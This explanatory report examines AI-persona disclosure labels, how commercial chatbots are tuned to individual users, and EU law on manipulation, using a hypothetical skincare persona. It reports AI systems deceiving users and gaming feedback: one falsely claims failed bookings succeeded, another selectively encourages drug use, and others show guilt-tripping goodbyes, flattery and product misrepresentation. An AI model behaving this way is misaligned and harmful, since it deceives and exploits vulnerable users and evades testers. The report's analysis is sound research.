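The researchers chose the 60 issues because a chatbot had been persuasive about them in an earlier study, so the averages do not describe political persuasion in general. But the reduction from the intent disclosure appeared in both the more and the less persuadable half of the issues. They tested one model with one style of persuasion on one occasion, and warn that people could get used to the disclosure if they saw it repeatedly. Participants also had to stay for two rounds, while a real user might leave after reading the disclosure.

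The experiment is hard to apply to sales personas mainly because its disclosure combined three facts whose effects it cannot separate: the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal the goal. The third may account for much of the effect, because people tend to become suspicious when they learn that someone has orders to hide something. A brand whose chatbot has no such orders could disclose only the other two facts, and might see a smaller effect.

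People also expect a shop's assistant to try to sell them something, whereas a stranger who argues for a tax policy could have many motives. "This assistant has instructions to sell you our serum" might therefore add as little to a chat with Mara as the AI label added here. Followers would be more likely to learn something new if the disclosure covered a more specific instruction, such as one to move buyers onto a subscription.

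Almost none of the participants thought they were talking to a person, so the experiment cannot show how a label would affect users who do. Two other papers suggest that it might not affect them much either. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that dialogue was similarly persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human, and Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may judge a factual argument by its facts, regardless of who supplied them.

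That reasoning is weaker for a persona that sells by claiming personal experience. A follower who believed "This cleared up my redness" would have good reason to reconsider after reading an identity label.

### A "Sponsored" label in a shopping chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure in a setting closer to Mara's work. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. A fifth of the books, picked at random, counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The table shows how often participants in each group chose a sponsored book.

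| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning said that the chatbot would promote some products, and a label appeared beside each promoted product. Together they formed a commercial disclosure with a little intent disclosure added. They removed about a sixth of the chatbot's persuasive effect (5.7 of 34.4 percentage points), measured against the chatbot that described the books neutrally.

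The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence of no effect than an equivalence test could provide. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 10 points. Judging by the standard errors, the label could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or increased them by 1. The two groups were also in separate studies about two weeks apart, so something other than the label may have differed. The experiment shows that a majority still chose a sponsored book after a clear warning, but it does not show that the label was useless.

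The label did so little because the chatbot behaved in nearly the same way with it as without it. The chatbot wrote at length and with enthusiasm about the sponsored books, and it gave the others flat descriptions or added reservations. Readers cannot learn from a label on a sponsored book that the book beside it has been treated unfairly. In some conversations the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

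Salvi and colleagues also asked participants afterwards whether the system had been biased and, if so, towards which products. Each participant's score was the percentage of the products they named that were actually sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. For the persuasive chatbot, the average score was 17.9% without "Sponsored" labels and only 35.1% with them, even though the labels showed which products were sponsored. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

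The researchers later explained the whole experiment and let participants exchange their book for a dollar. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the labels. That group apparently still learned something new from the full explanation.

### Warnings about flattery

A companion can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and a fourth read the same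 warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small, at most 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and repair the relationship.

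The warnings did not reliably change people's responses, but the experiment does not rule out a small benefit. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and for people's belief that they were right, the confidence intervals of both warnings extend to reductions of about 0.2. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer for willingness to repair the relationship, where the longer warning's interval extends only to an improvement of 0.09. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment does not show how much influence the chatbot had that a warning could remove.

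A warning about a chatbot's behaviour had much less effect here than in the political experiment, and the wording may explain some of the difference. "May agree with you" describes a general tendency, while the intent group in the British study read the chatbot's actual instructions and the exact opinion it would promote. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people accept a general warning as true of others but doubt that it applies to them.

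Their other explanation is that flattery works through feelings. None of the warnings made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for by the chatbot. People can argue with a statistic about tax, but they have little wish to argue when told they behaved reasonably. If this is right, an intent disclosure would work better against Mara's claims about niacinamide than her sympathy for a follower who feels ugly.

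### Reminders for people who are attached

New York and Washington require AI companions to remind users repeatedly that they are not human. Legislators hoped these reminders would make users less dependent. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed this in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument.

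People in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine, as participants in the British experiment did, and become attached anyway. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that this knowledge can strengthen the attachment. They reason that people confide in a chatbot because it will not judge them or gossip about them at school, and that confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them. Reminding people that the chatbot is a machine would then also remind them that it is safe to keep talking.

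The researchers also think reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human, so a notice could hurt most when they are loneliest. In the extreme case, the researchers fear that a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes research on people who felt addicted to chatbots. The researchers think that reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users do not know that the chatbot isn't real, but they do not expect reminders to be enough. Some users had cut down by taking up hobbies such as writing or drawing. For those with an emotional attachment, building relationships with people helped most.

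So the two groups disagree partly about which users a reminder is for. A user who thinks a person is typing needs the information, and nothing in Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument suggests withholding it. It is harder to decide whether to remind a user who already knows that no person is typing.

Commentators also disagree about when reminders should appear. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider those the riskiest moments for a reminder and want research into when to pause reminders. New York's and Washington's three-hour timers run regardless of what the user is talking about, so they follow neither suggestion. China's pop-up will go to users who show signs of dependence, the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are worried about.

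The case against reminders is plausible but unproven. It combines evidence about what users know and feel with a prediction about how they would react, and a single final message cannot show that reminders cause suicidal thoughts. The case for reminders has the same weakness. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning companion users to different reminders and following them for some weeks, but no published trial appears to have done this. According to Michigan State University (2026), Campos-Castillo and Laestadius want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

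A trial of hourly reminders is feasible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play games, and monitored whether they did so every day. The experiment studied the companion's social effects, not reminders, but a similar one could give some Replika users hourly notices and others none.

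### Long relationships and real purchases

The chat experiments were all short. Participants exchanged up to six rounds of messages about politics or eight about a personal conflict, and the book-buying task took about 11 minutes. The Replika paper cites research suggesting that it takes about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot. The experiments were therefore too short for participants to develop anything like a follower's two-month friendship with Mara.

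It is hard to guess which way the results would change. Followers might stop noticing a disclosure they see every evening, or they might trust Mara enough to excuse it. But over two months they might also notice that Mara ends every conversation about sleep by recommending a serum. Salvi and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, noting that repeated contact could increase the chatbot's influence or make people sceptical.

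The chat experiments are also limited because nobody in them spent their own money. The participants choosing books expected to get their choice for free, and 61% to 70% of each group gave it up when the researchers offered them a dollar instead, so they had little reason to resist a recommendation. Someone about to pay $30 a month for a serum might take a "Sponsored" label more seriously. The large field experiments on advertisements did observe real consumers, but the results above are for clicks and video plays, and many people who click never buy.

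A better test would follow new users of a persona like Mara for several months and compare what they spend, what they return and how dependent they feel. One group could get only an identity notice, a second could also learn who owns the persona, and a third could read the persona's sales instructions beside each recommendation. New York's law would not permit a group with no notice, so researchers there would have to compare each additional disclosure with the legal minimum.

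## How a persona is tuned to one person

Each participant in the disclosure experiments talked with a chatbot only once. A brand that runs a persona for months can keep a record of every follower, try different approaches and repeat the ones that sell. The system collects information about a person, draws inferences from it and adapts what the persona says. It then measures the result against a goal, such as a sale, and uses the result to adjust what the persona says next.

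### What the system collects

The brand behind Mara would start with what a follower writes in the chat, what time of night she writes, and which messages she ignores. It could add her clicks, purchases and returns from its online shop, and her tone of voice if she sends recordings.

Large companies already use conversations with AI to choose advertisements. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Meta would start doing so on 16 December 2025 with chats on Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and the company's smart glasses. According to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*, this includes both spoken and typed chats, and users cannot opt out. Meta said in its announcement, quoted by 9to5Mac, that more than a billion people use the assistant each month.

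Meta (2025) excludes religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership from advertising. That list should cover a follower's eczema, but it does not mention loneliness, a break-up or money worries, which might be more useful to a seller. In a letter asking the FTC to intervene, the American privacy group EPIC objects that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose the advertising use until October 2025. By then people had had two years to get used to confiding in the assistant.

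OpenAI places advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, the system selects them by "expected relevance and outcomes," using the context and intent of the conversation. If the user has turned on personalisation and memory, OpenAI may also draw on saved memories and recent chats. People who decline personalisation still get advertisements that match the current topic, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI counts views and taps and has said it will use early results to make the advertisements more relevant. In May 2026 it announced plans to extend the advertising test to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

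This is already a simple version of the loop, but OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers. It states that advertisements do not influence the answers and that advertisers cannot read the chats. A sales persona's answers are themselves advertisements, so it has no such separation.

### What it infers

Guessing people's traits from their online behaviour is an old technique. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that predicted personal traits from Facebook Likes with high accuracy. A chat contains much more information than a list of Likes. Someone who writes to Mara at two every morning and never mentions friends may be lonely. Someone who has twice paid full price without asking about discounts could probably pay more.

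There is little public evidence that companies score their customers for loneliness or willingness to pay. But a system can act on signs of either one without scoring or naming it, as long as it can predict what a person will do next.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has published a detailed account of a system that makes such predictions. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about how a user will react to a reply, including whether the user will agree, complain, gain an insight, end the session or come back within a few days. A skincare brand could train the same kind of model to predict a purchase.

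### How the persona adapts

An operator can adapt a persona in several ways, and can use them all at once.

| Method | What changes | Example with Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions that the language model gets before it replies | "This customer watches prices. Mention the discount." |
| Memory | Stored facts that software adds to the prompt | Mara asks whether the new job has got any easier |
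| Fine-tuning | The model itself, through further training on conversations that went well | Mara becomes warmer with anyone who mentions being alone |
| Choice among variants | Which of several drafts the follower receives | Software scores eight drafts and sends the one most likely to lead to a sale |

Fine-tuning can personalize a persona's replies even though every follower talks to the same model. The training can teach the model which reply to give to which cues, so two followers who write differently get different replies.

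Personal data has little effect if the model is not instructed to use it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size. Judges noticed emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model was also instructed to adapt to the person's emotional state, but in only seven when it had the data alone. The test did not measure whether the chatbot had guessed the emotion correctly.

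Commercial chatbots already seem to treat some users differently from others. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used real transcripts to infer the priorities that best explain each chatbot's replies. Replika gave more advice to users strongly attached to it, and GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk. These comparisons were exploratory, and neither difference shows an attempt to sell anything.

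### What the operator rewards

The operator has to choose a goal that software can measure. Meta used clicks for a model that helps advertisers write their copy. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected past advertisements that differed only in their text. They trained a reward model, a program that scores text, to recognise which version had drawn more clicks, then trained the writing model to produce text that scored highly. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers in early 2024, the new model raised click-through rates by 6.7% over one that had only imitated good examples. Meta's researchers would have preferred to reward purchases, but purchases are so rare that they make a noisy signal. *RELATE* (2026) describes another advertising model whose reward includes the conversion rate.

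A sales chatbot can learn from customers' progress towards a purchase. The vendor of Javo, a sales chatbot, trained it on pairs of replies from similar points in real conversations. In each pair, the preferred reply had come just before the customer moved closer to buying, and the other just before the customer stalled or left. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites, including 12 beauty and personal care sites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot. Visitors who used the chat were 21.6% more likely to buy with Javo than with a leading general-purpose model that had the same interface and instructions.

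Tannenbaum works for the vendor, and the trial does not show how much of the gain came from adapting to individuals. But both chatbots introduced themselves as "an AI shopping assistant," so the revenue gain occurred with their AI identity disclosed.

Operators of companions are more likely to reward time or return visits, which lead to subscriptions and advertising income. Slingshot AI tested its new model on Ash for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days rose by 2.60 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues had rewarded signs of therapeutic progress as well as engagement, and they acknowledge that others could use the method to pursue engagement alone.

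### How the result feeds back

If a follower buys something after Mara sympathises with her about sleeping badly, the brand learns something about her and everyone who writes like her. It will have Mara sympathise with her again and try the same approach on other poor sleepers.

The follower may change too. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users twice and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were more socially engaged with them at the second. Greater engagement produces more data, which makes the next round of tuning easier.

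Some of what the loop learns may be mere correlation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations in its chat logs lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. Flirting might prolong a conversation, or people who were going to stay anyway might flirt more. A model that learns from such logs could start flirting in either case, because the signal is the same.

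### Manipulation that nobody ordered

A brand could run this loop without anybody deciding to exploit lonely people. If sympathy late at night sells more serum, a system that maximises sales will come to offer it more often, and employees might see only that revenue is rising.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the mechanism with simulated users. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small language model, which already had safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from these users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In another, users discussed temptations such as drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model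 learned to recognise them and encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Such targeting is hard to catch because a tester who does not resemble the vulnerable 2% of users sees nothing wrong. The retrained models often did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. However, the experiment made vulnerable users easy to recognize, because their background text hinted that they were gullible or overdependent. Real customers give subtler clues, but newer models are also better at detecting them.

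Slingshot AI's work explains why systems so easily learn to flatter. Rewarding the model for users' return visits worked poorly, because it is hard to tell which reply led to a visit a week later. Reactions within the chat are a much clearer signal. In simulated conversations, rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the predicted improvement in return visits achieved with the full set of 26 signals. The simulated users also wrote less and revealed less distress. A developer who looked only at the return rate would have considered this version a success. Zhu and colleagues recognised the result as flattery and did not release it.

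Training a model to sell can also make it less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the choices of simulated shoppers who compared sales pitches. After training, one model's pitches won about 56% of comparisons with its earlier ones, and real people preferred them at the same rate. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, although it was instructed to stay truthful. With the other model, one training method increased misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% but hardly improved sales.

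### A worked example

Suppose Mara can recommend the serum in two ways. The friendship appeal is "I thought of you when I saw this." The bargain appeal is "It's 20% off until Sunday." Half of Mara's followers respond better to friendship and half to a bargain, and these are the shares that buy:

| | Friendship appeal | Bargain appeal |
|---|---|---|
| First half of followers | 10% | 4% |
| Second half of followers | 4% | 10% |

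If Mara uses the same appeal with everyone, 7% buy, whichever appeal it is. A test comparing the two appeals across all followers would show a tie, and the marketing department might conclude that wording doesn't matter. If Mara gives each follower the appeal that suits them, 10% buy. With 100,000 followers, that is 10,000 bottles instead of 7,000.

The system needs a cue that separates the two halves, such as whether someone writes after midnight. With a perfect cue, it could find the pattern quite reliably from about 1,300 conversations. A mediocre cue would still help, since 8.2% would buy if the system guessed right 70% of the time.

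If a disclosure lowered every rate in the table by one percentage point, the fixed appeal would sell to 6% and the tuned one to 9%. The tuned persona would still be three points ahead, and it would also outsell a fixed persona with no disclosure, which sells to 7%. A brand could therefore disclose and more than recover the lost sales by tuning.

Disclosure may reduce purchase rates by more than one percentage point. In a field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues (2019), which Tannenbaum cites, disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. An 80% cut in every rate would leave 1.4% without tuning and 2% with it, so tuning would still increase sales by 43%, the same proportion as before.

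The result would change if the disclosure hurt one appeal more than the other. Learning that Mara is software might halve the success rate of the friendship appeal but leave that of the discount unchanged. The tuned persona would then sell to 7.5%, compared with 7% for a persona that offered everyone the discount, so tuning would hardly be worth the trouble.

### When the user says goodbye

Some of the clearest evidence about how commercial companions behave comes from when users try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the service, and more often in longer ones. A goodbye is therefore a signal the software can use to detect that the user is about to leave.

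The researchers then tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used an emotional appeal to keep the user there:

| App | Goodbyes that met an emotional appeal |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
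| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user by the arm. Flourish, the exception, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. The other five apps sold them, and three of those also carried advertisements. This fits the idea that the operator's income shapes the companion's behaviour, but one exception is weak evidence. Models may also have learned clinginess from romantic fiction.

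De Freitas and colleagues tested the appeals by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four appeals also kept people longer, for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 of the continued conversations, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to go.

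In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated the company behind it. Claims of suffering and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" message had neither effect, although people recognised it as manipulative.

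The appeal that held people longest did no measurable harm to the company's reputation. A feedback loop that rewarded time spent in the app and penalised complaints would keep that appeal and drop the others. The audit does not show that any app runs such a loop, and it used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had little chance to tailor their appeals to a particular user. The experiments also measured extra seconds and messages, not subscriptions. But an operator with two months of a follower's chat history could learn which promise of "one more thing" would keep that follower chatting.

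### How much personal data adds

Studies disagree about how much a persuader gains from knowing its target. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents had personal information about them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the figures from the version published in 2025, which had 900 participants. With personal information, GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. Without personal information, GPT-4's lead over humans in the 2024 working paper was not statistically significant.

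The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with the data to a human without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 would have had anyway.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of personal data more directly and on a far larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A basic instruction to persuade moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. The study also gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the basic effect, and no version added more than one point. Telling the model to fill its messages with information added 2.29 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

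Hackenburg and colleagues' result is the more convincing on whether personal facts help in a political argument. Even the models without personal data replied to what each participant wrote, so the result does not show that tuning in general is weak. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. The researchers also used a reward model that read the conversation so far and picked the most promising of at least 12 replies (the last method in the table of adaptations). This added 2.32 points for two openly available models, but only 0.63 for models that large companies had already refined.

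Studies of advertising and donations are just as mixed. Four experiments with 1,788 people, summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that personalised ChatGPT messages had more influence than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so bad guesses can cost a seller money. Meguellati and colleagues found that AI-written advertisements tailored to personality were about as popular as human-written ones, winning 51.1% of comparisons, while AI advertisements built on general principles such as authority and scarcity won 59.1%. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that researchers should ask which kind of personalisation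 works, and by how much, instead of whether it works at all.

The worked example helps explain the disagreement. Tuning is useful when people respond to different appeals and the system can tell those people apart. If nearly everyone finds facts persuasive, as in the political chats, information about each person adds little. Shoppers differ more because their skin and budgets vary. A persona that remembers a customer's fragrance allergy will sell more and leave the customer better off.

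In an e-book shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasive chatbots linked sponsored books to the customer's tastes 65 percentage points more often than they did other books. Conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end with the customer choosing a sponsored book. Casting doubt on the alternatives was more strongly associated with that choice, but the chatbots chose their own tactics, so neither association proves a cause. A real seller would promote whatever suited the customer instead of random books, and might do better.

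Wei and colleagues tested more intimate data. Their 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot that, in some conversations, secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this data. Across the whole experiment, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without. The sample is tiny, and the chatbot with the data was also instructed to read the person's state and choose a suitable tone, which might have made it more persuasive even without the data.

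None of these studies compared the same sales persona with and without a customer's history while people spent their own money, so the three-point gain in the worked example may be far too high. But a much smaller gain would still be worthwhile for a brand. With 100,000 followers and a $30 serum, half a percentage point adds $15,000 in sales each time Mara makes a recommendation, and the brand already has the chat history.

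## Laws that limit the tuning itself

The brand behind Mara could attach every required label and still sell more by learning which approach works on each follower. A few laws deal with that learning directly, by making the operator reveal part of it or by prohibiting its worst uses.

Suppose one follower is a woman of 35 who lives alone and usually writes after midnight. The system has learned from thousands of earlier chats that people who write like her buy more if Mara expresses sympathy first. One night she mentions that she has nobody to talk to. Mara expresses sympathy, then offers to check on her every evening if she subscribes to the serum for €30 a month ($30 in the United States). The serum is real, the price is clear, and she knows that Mara is software owned by the brand.

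### Reading emotions from a voice

Article 50(3) of the AI Act requires anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The content of a typed message is not biometric data. Article 50(3) therefore requires a brand to tell a follower if its software detects sadness in her tone in a voice message, but not if the software works out from her words alone that she is lonely.

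Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), an AI companion is not automatically an emotion recognition system, but one that analyses voice or video calls may be. The draft also covers call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices, even if it never identifies the caller. It treats emotions as a broad category but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Mara's software could therefore detect from the follower's voice that she is tired without triggering the duty, and that information would be useful to a brand that sells to people who sleep badly.

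Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft treats keystrokes and click patterns as biometric data, so the way a customer types may count even though her words do not. One of the draft's examples is a shop that guesses customers' gender from their keystrokes to personalise advertising. That is biometric categorisation, which Article 50(3) also covers, so the shop would have to inform its customers.

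The notice can be very short because, according to the European Commission, deployers must tell people that the system is operating but need not explain why. "This call analyses your emotions" would be enough, without "so that we can offer you a subscription." The Act also classifies emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings much heavier duties, but IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the EU has postponed these to 2 December 2027.

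### Profiling and the right to refuse it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers typed messages too. It defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her interests or behaviour. The brand needs a legal basis for profiling the follower and must tell her what it uses her data for. If she asks, it must also give her a copy of the data, which can include inferences it has stored about her.

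She might learn very little from her request, because her file might contain only a number, such as a predicted 12% chance that she will buy after a sympathetic message.

Article 21 gives her a stronger right. She can object at any time to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the brand must then stop, even if it believes its business interests outweigh hers. The brand must also tell her about this right no later than its first communication with her, separately from other information.

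The brand would find an objection awkward to honor, because Mara's conversation and sales pitch draw on the same memories. Mara could still ask how the follower slept, but the brand could not use the answer to choose a sales approach. If the brand has trained the model to make offers to lonely people, deleting the follower's profile would change little, since the model would react to her next message in the same way. The safest solution would be to stop Mara from selling to her. Few followers would object, because someone who thinks of Mara as a friend has little reason to send the brand a legal objection.

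The GDPR protects some facts more strictly than others. Anything the follower writes about her eczema is health data, so the brand would normally need her explicit consent to use it for marketing. Loneliness is not on the list of sensitive data, although a record suggesting that she is depressed might count as health data.

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the AI companion Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not established a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. The case was not about using conversations to sell, so it is still unclear how the authorities would treat Mara's offer.

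### Explaining why someone got an advertisement

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to requiring disclosure of personalisation. Under Article 26, platforms must let users see, directly from an advertisement, the main criteria used to target them and how to change those criteria. If the brand pays Instagram to show Mara's video to women aged 25 to 40 who follow skincare accounts, a viewer can find that out. Platforms also may not target advertisements by profiling people they know to be minors, or by profiling anyone using sensitive data such as health or religion.

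Article 26 covers advertisements that somebody pays a platform to display, so it does not apply to Mara's private chat, where the messages are the brand's own. Even if it did apply, the criteria would explain little. They show why one person saw an advertisement and another did not, but Mara may make the same offer to every follower and change only the wording.

The EU requires more of political advertisers under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* summarise the regulation's rules on targeting. A targeted online political advertisement must come with an explanation of the targeting techniques, their main parameters and the logic behind them, including any use of AI. Advertisers may use only data collected from the targeted people themselves, with their explicit consent.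 They may not profile people using sensitive data or target anyone who is at least a year below voting age.

A similar rule for commerce would require the brand to ask the follower separately whether it could use her chats for selling. The brand would then have to show a notice beside the offer, such as "AI chose this message because you write late at night and said you had nobody to talk to," which would make the offer much less appealing.

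Google and Meta both stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU around the time the political rule took full effect, and both blamed its requirements. Small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters. If a skincare brand responded to a similar rule by giving up tuning, its customers would lose much less.

### The AI Act's two prohibitions

A brand that makes every disclosure required by Article 50 of the AI Act may still be breaking the law. According to Recital 137, part of the Act's preamble, meeting the transparency duties does not show that a system is lawful. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits certain uses of AI. Two of its prohibitions could cover a tuned persona.

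| | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it, with no separate test of informed decision-making |
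| Harm | Significant, and either actual or reasonably likely | The same |
| Intent | Not required if the system has the effect | The same |

A regulator has to establish every element in a column, along with a plausible causal link between them.

Mara's offer fits the first element of the manipulation ban fairly well. The European Commission gives the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages using someone's personal data or exploits their individual vulnerabilities. The brand doesn't need to have planned this, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, as the model that encouraged drug use in the previous section's experiment did. But if the manipulation is incidental, the company can avoid the ban if it took appropriate precautions.

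The ban covers manipulative techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The European Commission accepts in a footnote that a chatbot's notices may sometimes fail to prevent serious distortion of people's behaviour, in which case the ban could still apply.

The second element, distortion, requires more than a minor influence. Regulators normally judge this by the effect on an average member of the group that the system affects, but they can look at one particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for tuned personas because a message that works very well on one follower might have little effect on the average follower.

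Proof would still be difficult. Suppose the brand's records show that 8% of late-night writers subscribe, compared with 3% of other followers. A regulator could take this as evidence that Mara exploits loneliness. The brand could reply that people who sleep badly have worse skin, and so have more reason to subscribe. Comparing late-night writers who got the sympathetic offer with those who got a plain one would help settle this, and a brand that tests its messages may already have those figures.

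The brand would also argue that the offer was ordinary persuasion. Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising, and the European Commission does not consider personalising advertisements to people's preferences inherently manipulative. In its view, lawful persuasion is open about the system's objectives and gives people accurate information. Secretly reading customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy is manipulation. Mara's offer has elements of both, because the price was honest but the reason for the timing was hidden.

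### Loneliness as a vulnerability

The European Commission excludes loneliness from the ban on exploitation, although that ban looks like a better fit for the lonely follower. Anyone can be lonely, so the Commission does not regard loneliness as a specific social or economic situation. It accepts that exploiting loneliness may violate the ban on manipulation.

Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, and over-indebtedness or temporary unemployment may too. If Mara had picked the follower for writing about her own debts, the brand would be at greater risk under this ban. Choosing her because of her phone model would not be enough to trigger the ban, even though richer people tend to own expensive phones.

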